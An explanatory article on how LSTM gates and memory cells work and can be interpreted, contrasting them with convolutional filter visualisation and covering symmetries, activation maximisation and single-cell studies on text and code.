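# Visualising and interpreting the gates and memory cells of LSTM networks, compared with convolutional filters

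## What does an LSTM store, and what do its gates do?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences such as text or speech. It processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each item to the next. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the design in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). By 2015 engineers were using it for translation, speech recognition, handwriting and video, as Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei noted in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015).

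Training determines what each number in an LSTM's memory represents, so people who want to understand a trained LSTM have to work out the meanings afterwards. This is often easier with networks that process images, because researchers can display some of the learned parts as small pictures.

### Layers, filters and channels

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards through the layers to compute how the error would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

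Many layers in image networks are convolutional. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, such as five by five. The layer places this grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, then moves the grid along and repeats. The results form a new image, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls an activation map and most authors call a channel or feature map. A five-by-five filter that moves one pixel at a time across a 28-by-28 image produces a 24-by-24 channel. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and a filter for it has a grid of weights for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that because the weights are the same at every position, all the numbers in one channel respond to the same feature at different places.

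An LSTM is a type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every time step, just as convolutional networks apply the same weights at every location (*A Selective Overview of Deep Learning*, 2019).

### One rule for every time step

The simplest recurrent network has a single update rule:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at time step $t$. In a network that reads text character by character, $x_t$ is usually a vector with one position for each character of the alphabet, holding a 1 at the current character and 0 everywhere else. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before. $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights (matrices) and $b$ is a vector of constants, all of which training adjusts. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1. The network computes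 $h_1$ from the first character, $h_2$ from the second character and $h_1$, and so on to the end, using the same $W$, $U$ and $b$ at every step.

In principle, $h_t$ can hold information from the start of the sequence, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) observe in *RNNs and LSTMs* that in practice it mostly reflects recent inputs. Their example is "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", a network has to retain the plural "flights" while it reads past the closer, singular "airline". They say the simple network has trouble with this because the same hidden state has to serve the present output and carry information forward for later ones, and because the training signal fades as it travels back through time.

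Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked out the second problem in detail. At each step backwards, the error signal is multiplied by a weight times the slope of the activation function. The signal shrinks exponentially if these factors are below 1 in size, and grows exponentially if they are above 1. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves about 0.00003 of the signal after a hundred steps. The slope of the logistic sigmoid, a common activation function, is never more than 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 in size gives a factor below 1.

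### The memory cell of 1997

Their remedy was a unit that feeds its own value back to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0 and no squashing function. Without other input, the unit keeps its value indefinitely, and an error signal passes back through it without shrinking or growing. They named this loop the constant error carrousel.

A unit like that still has to connect to the rest of the network, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber saw two conflicts there. An incoming weight has to let relevant inputs in but also protect the stored value from later irrelevant ones. An outgoing weight has to make the stored value available at the right moment but otherwise keep it from disturbing other units. A fixed weight cannot do both, so they added gates, which are small units whose value depends on the current situation and multiplies whatever passes through. An input gate controls what enters the cell, and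 an output gate controls what leaves it.

One of their tests required the memory to hold only a single yes-or-no fact. The network read one of two sequences of symbols that differed only in their first and last symbols, and the last symbol was always a copy of the first. To predict the last symbol, the network had to store which symbol came first through all the steps in between. With a gap of 100 steps, the LSTM learned the task in all 18 trials, after about 5,000 sequences on average. Two standard training methods for ordinary recurrent networks never succeeded at that gap, and one of them also failed at a gap of ten.

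Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used "short-term memory" for a network's activations, the numbers that change with every input, and "long-term memory" for its weights, which change slowly during training and hold general knowledge about the data. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) uses this distinction to explain the name "long short-term memory". The memory cell is an intermediate kind of storage, made of activations that can last much longer than usual. An LSTM's cells therefore store information about the sequence it is currently reading, while general knowledge about language is stored in its weights.

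The original cell could not reset itself. On a continuous stream of input, with no marked beginnings and ends, its value could grow without limit. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins fixed this in *Learning to Forget* (2000) by adding a third gate, the forget gate, which scales the old value before the cell carries it over. Today's standard LSTM has all three gates.

### The equations

Software libraries and most recent papers use the following form, here with the symbols of PyTorch's *LSTM* documentation (PyTorch is a widely used library for building neural networks) and its pairs of constants merged into one:

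$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate value}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
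\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, where the first number in one vector is multiplied by the first number in the other, the second by the second, and so on. All six vectors have the same length, and each position in them is one memory cell with its own three gates. The largest single-layer LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained had 512 cells and about 1.3 million weights.

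The first four lines have the same form as the update rule of the simple network, each with its own weights. The fifth line updates the memory cell by adding the old content, scaled by the forget gate, to the candidate, scaled by the input gate. A forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0 leave the content unchanged. In the last line, the output gate sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network.

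Cells affect one another only through the hidden state. The first four lines combine values from different cells by multiplying $h_{t-1}$ by $U$, while the fifth and sixth use only each cell's own values. In an LSTM with several layers, the hidden state of one layer is also the input $x_t$ of the next.

The letter $g$ causes some confusion. PyTorch lists $g_t$ among the gates, as the "cell gate", but $g_t$ runs from -1 to 1 and supplies content, while a gate only scales content. According to the *Critical Review*, $g$ does not stand for gate.

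In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants, each different in one respect, on speech, handwriting and polyphonic music. Across 5,400 training runs, none of the variants was significantly better than the standard, and the parts that mattered most were the forget gate and the tanh in the last line. Karpathy and colleagues pointed out that such comparisons measure a part's effect on the overall score but don't show what a given gate does at a given point in a text.

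### A cell that tracks quotation marks

Karpathy and colleagues call it "a simple exercise" to choose weights by hand so that one memory cell records whether the current character is inside a quotation. Suppose the cell starts at 0 and the text uses curly quotation marks, so the opening and closing marks are different characters. The network reads an opening mark, three letters and a closing mark.

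| Character | $f_t$ | $i_t$ | $g_t$ | $c_t$ | $h_t$ if $o_t = 1$ | $h_t$ if $o_t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening mark | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
| first letter | 1 | 0 | any | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
| second letter | 1 | 0 | any | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
| third letter | 1 | 0 | any | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
| closing mark | 0 | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the opening mark, the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so the candidate value replaces the cell's contents: $0 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. At each letter, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell's value stays the same: $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times g_t = 0.9$. At the closing mark, both gates are 0, so the cell returns to 0. With the output gate open, the hidden value during the quotation is $\tanh(0.9)$, about 0.72.

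A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, but it gets close enough to keep or erase a cell's value. Suppose the forget gate has a constant of 6 and a weight of -12 for either mark, so that it equals $\sigma(6)$, or 0.998, at letters and $\sigma(-6)$, or 0.002, at marks. The input gate has a constant of -6 and a weight of 12 for the opening mark only, and the candidate is 0.9 at that mark and 0 elsewhere. The cell then rises to 0.898 at the opening mark, falls to 0.891 over the three letters and drops to 0.002 at the closing mark.

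Straight quotation marks are harder because the opening and closing marks are the same character. $x_t$ is therefore the same for both, yet the input gate has to be 1 at the first and 0 at the second, so the difference must come from $h_{t-1}$. If the output gate is shut and no other cell carries the same information, the gates' inputs don't distinguish an opening mark from a closing one, and the scheme fails. Some versions of the LSTM avoid this with peephole connections, which run from a cell's content straight to its own gates. The equations above don't include them, and without them, as Greff and colleagues explain, a cell can influence its gates only through an open output gate.

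Karpathy and colleagues found cells that stay on inside quotations in networks trained on real text, but training need not produce such cells. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already noticed that, early in training, a network may use a memory cell as a constant or store the same information in two cells.

### Why the cell state and the hidden state need separate inspection

In the last column of the table, the hidden value is 0 throughout, while the cell holds 0.9 for four steps. Someone who recorded only hidden states would conclude that this cell does not respond to quotations. They could also mistake a change in the output gate for a change in the cell. If the output gate opens halfway through the quotation, the hidden value jumps from 0 to 0.72 although the stored content has not changed.

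According to Jurafsky and Martin, the hidden state holds the information needed at the current step, and the cell state also keeps information needed at later steps. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) likewise treats the output as the exposed part of a larger hidden memory.

The tanh in the last equation also shrinks the differences between large cell values. The cell state is a running sum, so it can go well beyond 1. A cell that adds 0.5 for every item it counts reaches 2 after four items and 5 after ten. With the output gate fully open, the corresponding hidden values are nearly the same, at 0.964 and 0.9999.

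PyTorch's standard LSTM function makes the cell state hard to inspect. It returns the top layer's hidden state at every time step, but it returns the cell state only at the last one and does not return the gates at all. To follow a memory cell through a text, a researcher has to feed in the characters one by one and save the cell state each time, or recompute everything from the weights.

### The gated recurrent unit

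*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) proposed the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate cell state. An update gate $z_t$ blends the old hidden state with a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, so that $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$. A reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate.

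*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) points out that a GRU has no output gate, so its whole state is open to the rest of the network at every step. There is therefore only one vector to record. The formula above comes from that paper. In the original paper by Cho and colleagues, $z_t$ multiplies the old state instead, so an update gate near 1 keeps the old state there but replaces it in the later version. Anyone reading a plot of GRU gates has to check which version the network uses.

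## Why can a convolutional filter be drawn when an LSTM gate cannot?

Researchers commonly draw four things for an image network: the weights of a filter, the channel it produces, the real images that give a unit (any single number or channel inside a network) its highest values, and synthetic images made to push those values even higher. An LSTM also has weights and units, and their values can be printed as coloured squares, but the arrangement of the squares isn't meaningful for an LSTM gate as it is for a convolutional filter.

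### What people draw for an image network

Rescaling a first-layer filter's red, green and blue weights to the range of pixel brightness turns them into a small colour image. The filter's response to a patch is $w \cdot p$, where $w$ is the filter's weights and $p$ is the patch's pixels. Among patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the response is largest for the one proportional to $w$, so the image also shows the patch that gives the highest response. For example, a filter with a light stripe next to a dark one responds most to a light-dark edge at the same angle.

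A channel has the same layout as the photograph, so a researcher can lay it over the photograph and see where the filter responded.

For a unit deeper in the network, a researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out two weaknesses of this method. The collection may not contain an image that activates the unit strongly. And if the researcher keeps every image above some threshold, many will be only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can change much of the selection and suggest a different meaning for the unit.

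Activation maximisation builds an image from scratch instead. It searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise. An algorithm computes how the expression in brackets would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats:

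$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, the method resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The search can get stuck at an image that no small change improves, even if a quite different image would give a higher value.

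Without a penalty, the image that the search produces often looks like fine-grained noise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists the remedies tried so far: penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image during the search, requiring the activation to stay high after small shifts, and adjusting spatial frequencies instead of pixels. Each remedy adds an assumption about natural images, so the final picture looks sensible partly because of the researcher's choices rather than the network.

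### Why first-layer filters look alike

The first layer of a network trained on photographs nearly always learns colour blobs and Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out from the centre. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) note in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that these filters appear across datasets and training objectives, including some that use no labels. They are so common that researchers suspect a bug if they get anything else.

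Yosinski and colleagues then measured how far this generality extends. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third caused a slight drop in accuracy, and the fourth to seventh caused a larger one. The change of classes explains only part of that drop, because accuracy also fell when they froze a network's own early layers and retrained the rest on the same classes. Neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other in ways that retraining could not recover.

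In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found evidence against the idea that edges and blobs are simply the best features for recognising objects. They measured how strongly the whole set of first-layer filters responds to coarse and fine patterns. The resulting profile was nearly identical for networks with different random starting weights (correlations of 0.97 or more), and it stayed similar (0.90 to 0.96) when they trained on randomly assigned labels, which carry no information about objects. Freezing the first layer at random weights hardly changed the accuracy of deep networks. They also derived a formula for the profile in a simplified network without activation functions, based on the learning rate, the number of training steps and how pixel values vary together in the training images. The formula fitted ordinary networks well too.

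Their measure does not change when the filters are replaced with rotated mixtures of themselves, so it explains the range of frequencies but not why individual filters look like edges. Still, it suggests that the best-known pictures of what a network has learned mostly reflect the statistics of photographs.

### What goes wrong with an LSTM

Karpathy and colleagues trained a 512-cell network on *War and Peace*, which uses 87 different characters. The forget gate of one memory cell has 87 weights for the current character and 512 for the previous hidden state.

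The 87 input weights can be read individually because each belongs to a known character. A large positive weight for the full stop, for example, means that a full stop pushes the gate towards 1. But the order of the characters is arbitrary, so the weights form a labelled list rather than a picture. Networks that read whole words usually first turn each word into a vector of learned numbers, so each weight multiplies a coordinate that has no name. Sensor readings have names, such as temperature or pressure, but usually no natural arrangement on a page.

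The 512 recurrent weights, about 85% of the total, act on the hidden state. Each determines how strongly another cell's output affects this gate. Knowing that is useful only if we already know what the other cell represents, and that cell's gates depend on the hidden state in the same way.

Even a full understanding of the weights into one gate would not settle what ends up in the cell. If the cell starts at 0, applying the update rule repeatedly gives

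$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big( \prod_{k=s+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot i_s \odot g_s$$

where the products are taken cell by cell. What the cell holds from step $s$ is the candidate value at that step, times the input gate at that step, times every forget gate since. Suppose the candidate was 0.9, the input gate was 0.5 and ten forget gates of 0.9 followed. The contribution is then 0.16. If just one of those ten gates had been 0.01, it would be 0.002. The weights into the candidate therefore show only what the cell could store.

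A convolutional filter gives the same response to the same patch wherever it appears. The value of an LSTM gate depends on the hidden state as well as the current input, and therefore on everything the network has read, so there is no patch of fixed size to draw. An LSTM may treat the same character in opposite ways, as it has to with straight quotation marks, because the same mark opens and closes a quotation.

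A gate only scales content, so even if we knew exactly when a forget gate is near 1, we would not know what it preserves.

### Two senses of "it depends on the task"

People often say that how to visualise an LSTM depends on the task. This can mean two different things.

A cell's values are easier to display for text than for speech, because a researcher can print the text and colour each character according to the cell's value. *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (2016) gives the difficulty of displaying speech as one reason why researchers had used visualisation less for speech than for images and text. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) add in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* that interpreting coloured text often takes detailed knowledge of the data, which is a problem for other kinds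 of sequence.

What an LSTM's cells store depends on its training, and can change while the form of the display stays the same. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) trained small networks to recover, from an LSTM's cell state, which character it had read one step ago, two steps ago and so on. They drew the results as a grid, with characters along one side, steps back along the other and shading to show accuracy. An LSTM trained on Shakespeare and one trained on the *Wall Street Journal* produced visibly different grids. When they trained the Shakespeare network further on 5% of the newspaper text, its grid looked more like the newspaper network's.

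In image networks, the way to display a unit hardly ever depends on the task, because the input is always a picture. What the unit has learned does depend on the task, increasingly so towards the last layer. In LSTMs, both depend on the task (covered in a later section), and a cell that looks meaningless may only lack a good method of display.

### Many sets of weights for one LSTM

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves a network's output the same for every input. An LSTM has a great many of these symmetries, and they determine which features of a drawing could be meaningful.

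The simplest way to change an LSTM's weights without changing its output is to reorder the cells. Suppose the matrix $P$ reorders the entries of a vector and $P^\top$ restores the original order. For each of the three gates and the candidate, the input weights $W$ become $PW$, the recurrent weights $U$ become $PUP^\top$ and the biases $b$ become $Pb$. Any layer that reads the hidden state must also change, so an output layer's weights $V$ become $VP^\top$. All other operations in the LSTM work cell by cell, so the new network computes the same cell values in a different order. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists the same rows, columns and biases that must move together. With $n$ cells, there are $n!$ possible orders.

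It is also possible to flip the sign of any cell. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each cell to leave alone and -1 for each cell to flip, so that $DD$ changes nothing. The new weights are

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_g' &= D W_g, \quad b_g' = D b_g, \quad U_g' = D U_g D\\
U_i' &= U_i D, \quad U_f' = U_f D, \quad U_o' = U_o D, \quad V' = V D
\end{aligned}
$$

and all others stay as they were. In words, this negates the weights and the constant that feed the flipped cell's candidate value, and every weight that reads its output. (The weight from a cell's output to its own candidate is in both groups, so it changes sign twice and stays the same.)

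To check this, suppose that at some step the new network has $c_{t-1}' = Dc_{t-1}$ and $h_{t-1}' = Dh_{t-1}$. This is true at the start if both networks' cell and hidden states are initially 0.

1. Each gate computes $U D D h_{t-1} = U h_{t-1}$, so the gates have the same values as before.
2. The candidate is $\tanh$ of $D$ times its old argument. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, this equals $Dg_t$.
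3. The cell state is $f_t \odot Dc_{t-1} + i_t \odot Dg_t = Dc_t$.
4. The hidden state is $o_t \odot \tanh(Dc_t) = Dh_t$, and the output is $VDDh_t = Vh_t$, as before.

The same argument applies to every later step in the sequence. With $n$ cells there are $2^n$ choices of sign, so together with reordering there are $n! \times 2^n$ versions of one LSTM. The axes of an $n$-dimensional cube can be reordered and reversed in the same number of ways, and *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) calls the group hyperoctahedral. An LSTM with two cells has 8 versions, and one with 512 cells has more than $10^{1320}$.

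The quotation cell from the previous section held 0.9 inside quotations, but a flipped version that holds -0.9 works just as well. Karpathy and colleagues coloured negative values red and positive ones blue. Neither colour means "on", because a cell that is blue inside quotations after one training run could equally be red after another.

A gate's sign cannot be flipped the way a cell's can, because $\sigma(-z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, not $-\sigma(z)$. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) describes the same constraint in an LSTM whose contents change sign when a person's pose is mirrored. The gates had to stay unchanged, because if a gate and a cell both changed sign, their product would not. A forget gate near 1 therefore means "keep" in every LSTM, which makes gate values easier to compare between networks than cell values.

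Rotating an LSTM's memory into axes that mix several cells does not work, because gates scale each number separately. For example, if two cells hold 1 and 3 and their forget gates are 1 and 0, they hold 1 and 0 afterwards. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same memory goes from (2.83, 1.41) to (0.71, -0.71). That would require gates of 0.25 and -0.5, but a gate cannot be negative. The tanh causes a similar problem. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a theorem that, for most activation functions, the only changes that pass through the function are reorderings combined with a rescaling of each unit.

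This makes it natural to inspect single cells. The changes listed above only renumber an LSTM's cells and possibly flip their signs, whereas in a memory without gates or activation functions, any rotated set of axes would work equally well, so looking at one coordinate would be arbitrary. This doesn't mean that each cell has a single meaning, because training can spread one fact over many cells or use one cell for several unrelated facts.

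The list may also be incomplete. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) explains Fefferman's proof that two feedforward tanh networks with the same output for every input differ only in the order and sign of their hidden units. The derivation here shows that these changes are harmless in an LSTM and that rotations are not, but it does not rule out other harmless changes. Networks can also be approximately equivalent. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) studied simple tanh networks, but not LSTMs, by rewriting their recurrent weights in rotated axes and deleting groups of connections there. In one network that had learned to repeat a sequence, deleting one group left accuracy at 100%, while deleting another cut it to 64%. The groups that could be deleted without harm varied with the task and the trained network.

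The symmetries also mean that an image of an LSTM's recurrent weights can be misleading. Renumbering the cells shuffles the image's rows and columns without changing what the network does, so any pattern may be an accident of numbering. By contrast, *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that rearranging the spatial positions within a convolutional filter changes what the network does. The layout of the input image determines where each weight belongs in the filter.

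### How good are the pictures of image networks?

The contrast with LSTMs is smaller in deeper convolutional layers, where nobody can tell what a filter detects by looking at its weights. Each filter has one grid of weights for every channel in the previous layer. A three-by-three filter over 256 channels therefore has 256 small grids, and the order of the channels is arbitrary, like the order of cells in an LSTM.

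In some recent networks, called depthwise-separable networks, each spatial filter acts on a single channel and a separate step mixes the channels, so researchers can draw the spatial filters at any depth. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) builds on earlier work that grouped millions of these filters into eight types, including a blurring filter, a sharpening filter and several that measure the difference between neighbouring positions. Replacing the learned filters with idealised versions of the eight gave almost the same accuracy. The drawings show what a filter does to a channel, such as blurring it, but not what the channel represents, which depends on mixing weights that have no spatial layout.

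For ordinary deep networks, the remaining methods are top images and activation maximisation. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much each helps people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photographs (guessing would give 50%). They were also faster and more confident with photographs. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range, so the test was easy, and ordinary photographs would probably be harder to judge.

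In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that produce misleading pictures of what their units respond to. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being synthesised, and routes the two differently. They could then make a unit that responds to feathers in photographs yield a synthetic image of anything, including the Mona Lisa. Scrambling the pictures for a whole layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

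Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary, unrigged network. They compared the activations produced by photographs of a class with those produced by the synthetic image for that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, these activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest responses is not enough to predict whether a new input will produce a high or a low one. Two functions can have the same peak and differ everywhere else. The proof does not depend on the inputs being images, so it also applies to an LSTM cell. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

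Newer methods don't rely purely on maximising a unit's activation. Görgün and colleagues adjust the synthetic image until its activations in several layers match the distribution of those from real reference images. In a study with 58 people, participants rated the results as clearer than those of older methods. A separate image-recognition model identified the intended class for 67% of the images made from one standard network, compared with 13% for a leading older method and 69% for real photographs. The method addresses the complaint that people can't recognise the pictures, but it needs suitable reference images, and a recognisable image may not show everything the unit responds to.

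Zhou and colleagues replace the search for one best image with sampling from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. At $\beta = 0$ the samples are ordinary images, and as $\beta$ grows they move towards the unit's preferred ones. The method uses an image generator to stand in for $p$, so its results depend on how well that generator represents natural images.

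### Activation maximisation on text

Activation maximisation needs an input that can change gradually. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but words are discrete, so "horse" cannot be adjusted by a small amount to give another word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, looked for ways to overcome this limitation, using a network of two GRUs trained on 566,435 image captions. One GRU predicted the next word and the other predicted visual features of the scene.

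The researchers' simplest attempt adjusted the word vectors directly, but the resulting vectors did not correspond to words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction. The version that worked used the Gumbel softmax trick, which gives each position in the phrase a probability for every word in the vocabulary, adds random noise and gradually concentrates the probability on one word. It found five-word phrases with higher activations than any the researchers could find by searching the captions.

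The phrases are not sentences. For one unit, the best phrase in the captions was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48, and the optimised one was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64. Optimisation also showed that a unit linked to the word "race" responded to both horses and motorcycles, whereas the best phrase from the caption search was only about horses.

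Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation means a better description, but the later results on images give reason to doubt this. They also had trouble with individual GRU units, so they optimised groups of units instead. A GRU unit's value stays between -1 and 1 and reaches the limit so easily that many phrases score equally well. An LSTM's cell state, by contrast, has no fixed upper limit, so for a cell that counts something, the input with the highest value may just be the longest one allowed. Five words are also too few to show what a cell does over a hundred steps. Later researchers applied activation maximisation to BERT, a language model without recurrence, again by adjusting vectors instead of words (*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, 2023).

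### Convolution or pictures?

Changing one thing at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Network and input | Input weights of one unit or gate | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional filter on photographs | A small colour picture | None |
| Ordinary, non-convolutional unit on photographs | A picture as large as the photograph | None |
| Convolutional filter on word vectors | A grid with word order along one side and unnamed coordinates along the other | None |
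| LSTM gate that reads whole video frames | A picture as large as the frame | One per cell, in arbitrary order |
| LSTM gate that reads a photograph pixel by pixel | A single number for a grey image | One per cell, in arbitrary order |

First-layer weights look like pictures because the input is a picture and each unit reads many pixels at once. This can happen without convolution, and a convolutional filter applied to word vectors doesn't look like a picture. When a network does apply convolution to a photograph, one small picture describes the filter at every position, and the resulting channel is a map of the photograph. Recurrent networks share weights across time in a similar way, but the weights that act on their own earlier state have no spatial layout. Some recurrent networks recover part of this layout by arranging their memory as a grid, as a later section describes.

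Hasani and colleagues studied a case like the one in the last row of the table. They trained a 64-cell LSTM to recognise handwritten digits from a sequence of 784 pixels. Although the input was a picture, the weights could not be drawn as one. So they took each cell out of the network, fed it a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, and measured how long its output took to settle. The order of the cells from fast to slow roughly matched how soon they reacted when the whole network read a 6. The method only approximates a cell's behaviour, because an isolated cell lacks the signals it normally gets from the others, but it needs no picture or text.

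Zhou and colleagues argue that units are harder to match to concepts in image networks than in language models, because images blend many things together while text comes in separate symbols. A researcher who sees an LSTM cell switch on at an opening bracket and off at the closing one can state a precise hypothesis and test it on other texts. A record of each cell's value at every character is the closest thing an LSTM has to a channel in a convolutional network.

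## What can be learned by watching single memory cells?

The simplest way to study an LSTM's memory is to follow the value of one cell through a text and look for a pattern. Karpathy and colleagues did this in 2015 with networks that read text one character at a time and predict the next one. Text suits the method because a reader can easily see where a quotation, a bracketed passage or a line begins and ends.

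### Colouring a text by one cell

The procedure needs only a trained network and something for it to read.

1. Feed in a passage one character at a time and save the cell state $c_t$ after each character.
2. Pick one cell and take the tanh of its value at every step, which gives a number between -1 and 1.
3. Print the passage and colour each character by that number, from red at -1 to blue at 1.
4. Look for something that the red or blue stretches have in common, and check the guess on other passages.

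Colouring by $\tanh(c_t)$ instead of the hidden state keeps a stored value visible when the output gate is closed, but large values still look alike.

A cell's behaviour on one passage usually has several possible explanations. If a cell is blue inside the quotations of a novel, it may be tracking the quotation marks or responding to conversational language, such as frequent use of "I" and "you". Testing it on a quoted legal notice, or on dialogue printed without quotation marks, would show which explanation is right.

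### Cells for lines, quotations and code

Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks on two texts. *War and Peace* has about 3.3 million characters, almost all plain English. The Linux kernel's source code has about 6.2 million, with brackets and indentation that follow strict rules. They took their examples from the best LSTM for each text. For the novel, this was a three-layer network. It had about as many weights as the single-layer network of 512 cells, which implies roughly 240 cells per layer, or a little over 700 in all.

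One cell tracked the position within a line. Its value started high after each line break and fell slowly with every character until the next break. Other cells switched on inside quotations, inside the brackets that follow "if" in code, or inside comments and strings (quoted text in a program). Another cell's value rose as the indentation deepened.

The networks' predictions fit these findings. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from the previous 20 by counting what followed similar sequences in the training text. Lines in their copy of *War and Peace* break about every 70 characters, too far apart for the 20-gram model to track, and line breaks were among the characters the LSTM predicted clearly better. In the Linux code, the LSTM was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening one was within 20 characters.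 Its lead grew for distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. The LSTM must therefore store something about lines and braces, but the comparison doesn't establish that it relies on the cells they displayed.

The most surprising example was a quotation cell that stayed on for about 230 characters, even though Karpathy and colleagues had let the training gradient reach back only 100 characters to limit computation. The network therefore could not learn directly from an error at character 230 to keep what it had stored at character 1. The researchers suggested that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

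The equations make this plausible, because an LSTM applies the same weights at step 100 as at every other step. The hand-set quotation cell from the first section, with a forget gate of $\sigma(6)$, would hold 0.90 at the opening mark, 0.70 after 100 more characters and 0.51 after 230. A gate that holds a value well enough for short quotations also works for much longer ones if no other cell interferes.

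### How many cells can people read?

Karpathy and colleagues did not publish a count of interpretable cells with these results. Karpathy's informal estimate that year was about 5%, and he could not interpret what a large share of the rest did.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, reported that meaningful single cells were rare in their networks for text and biological sequences, apart from cells for quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in an LSTM they trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, they found cells that switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when its length varied. They attributed this to the more regular long-term structure of the music.

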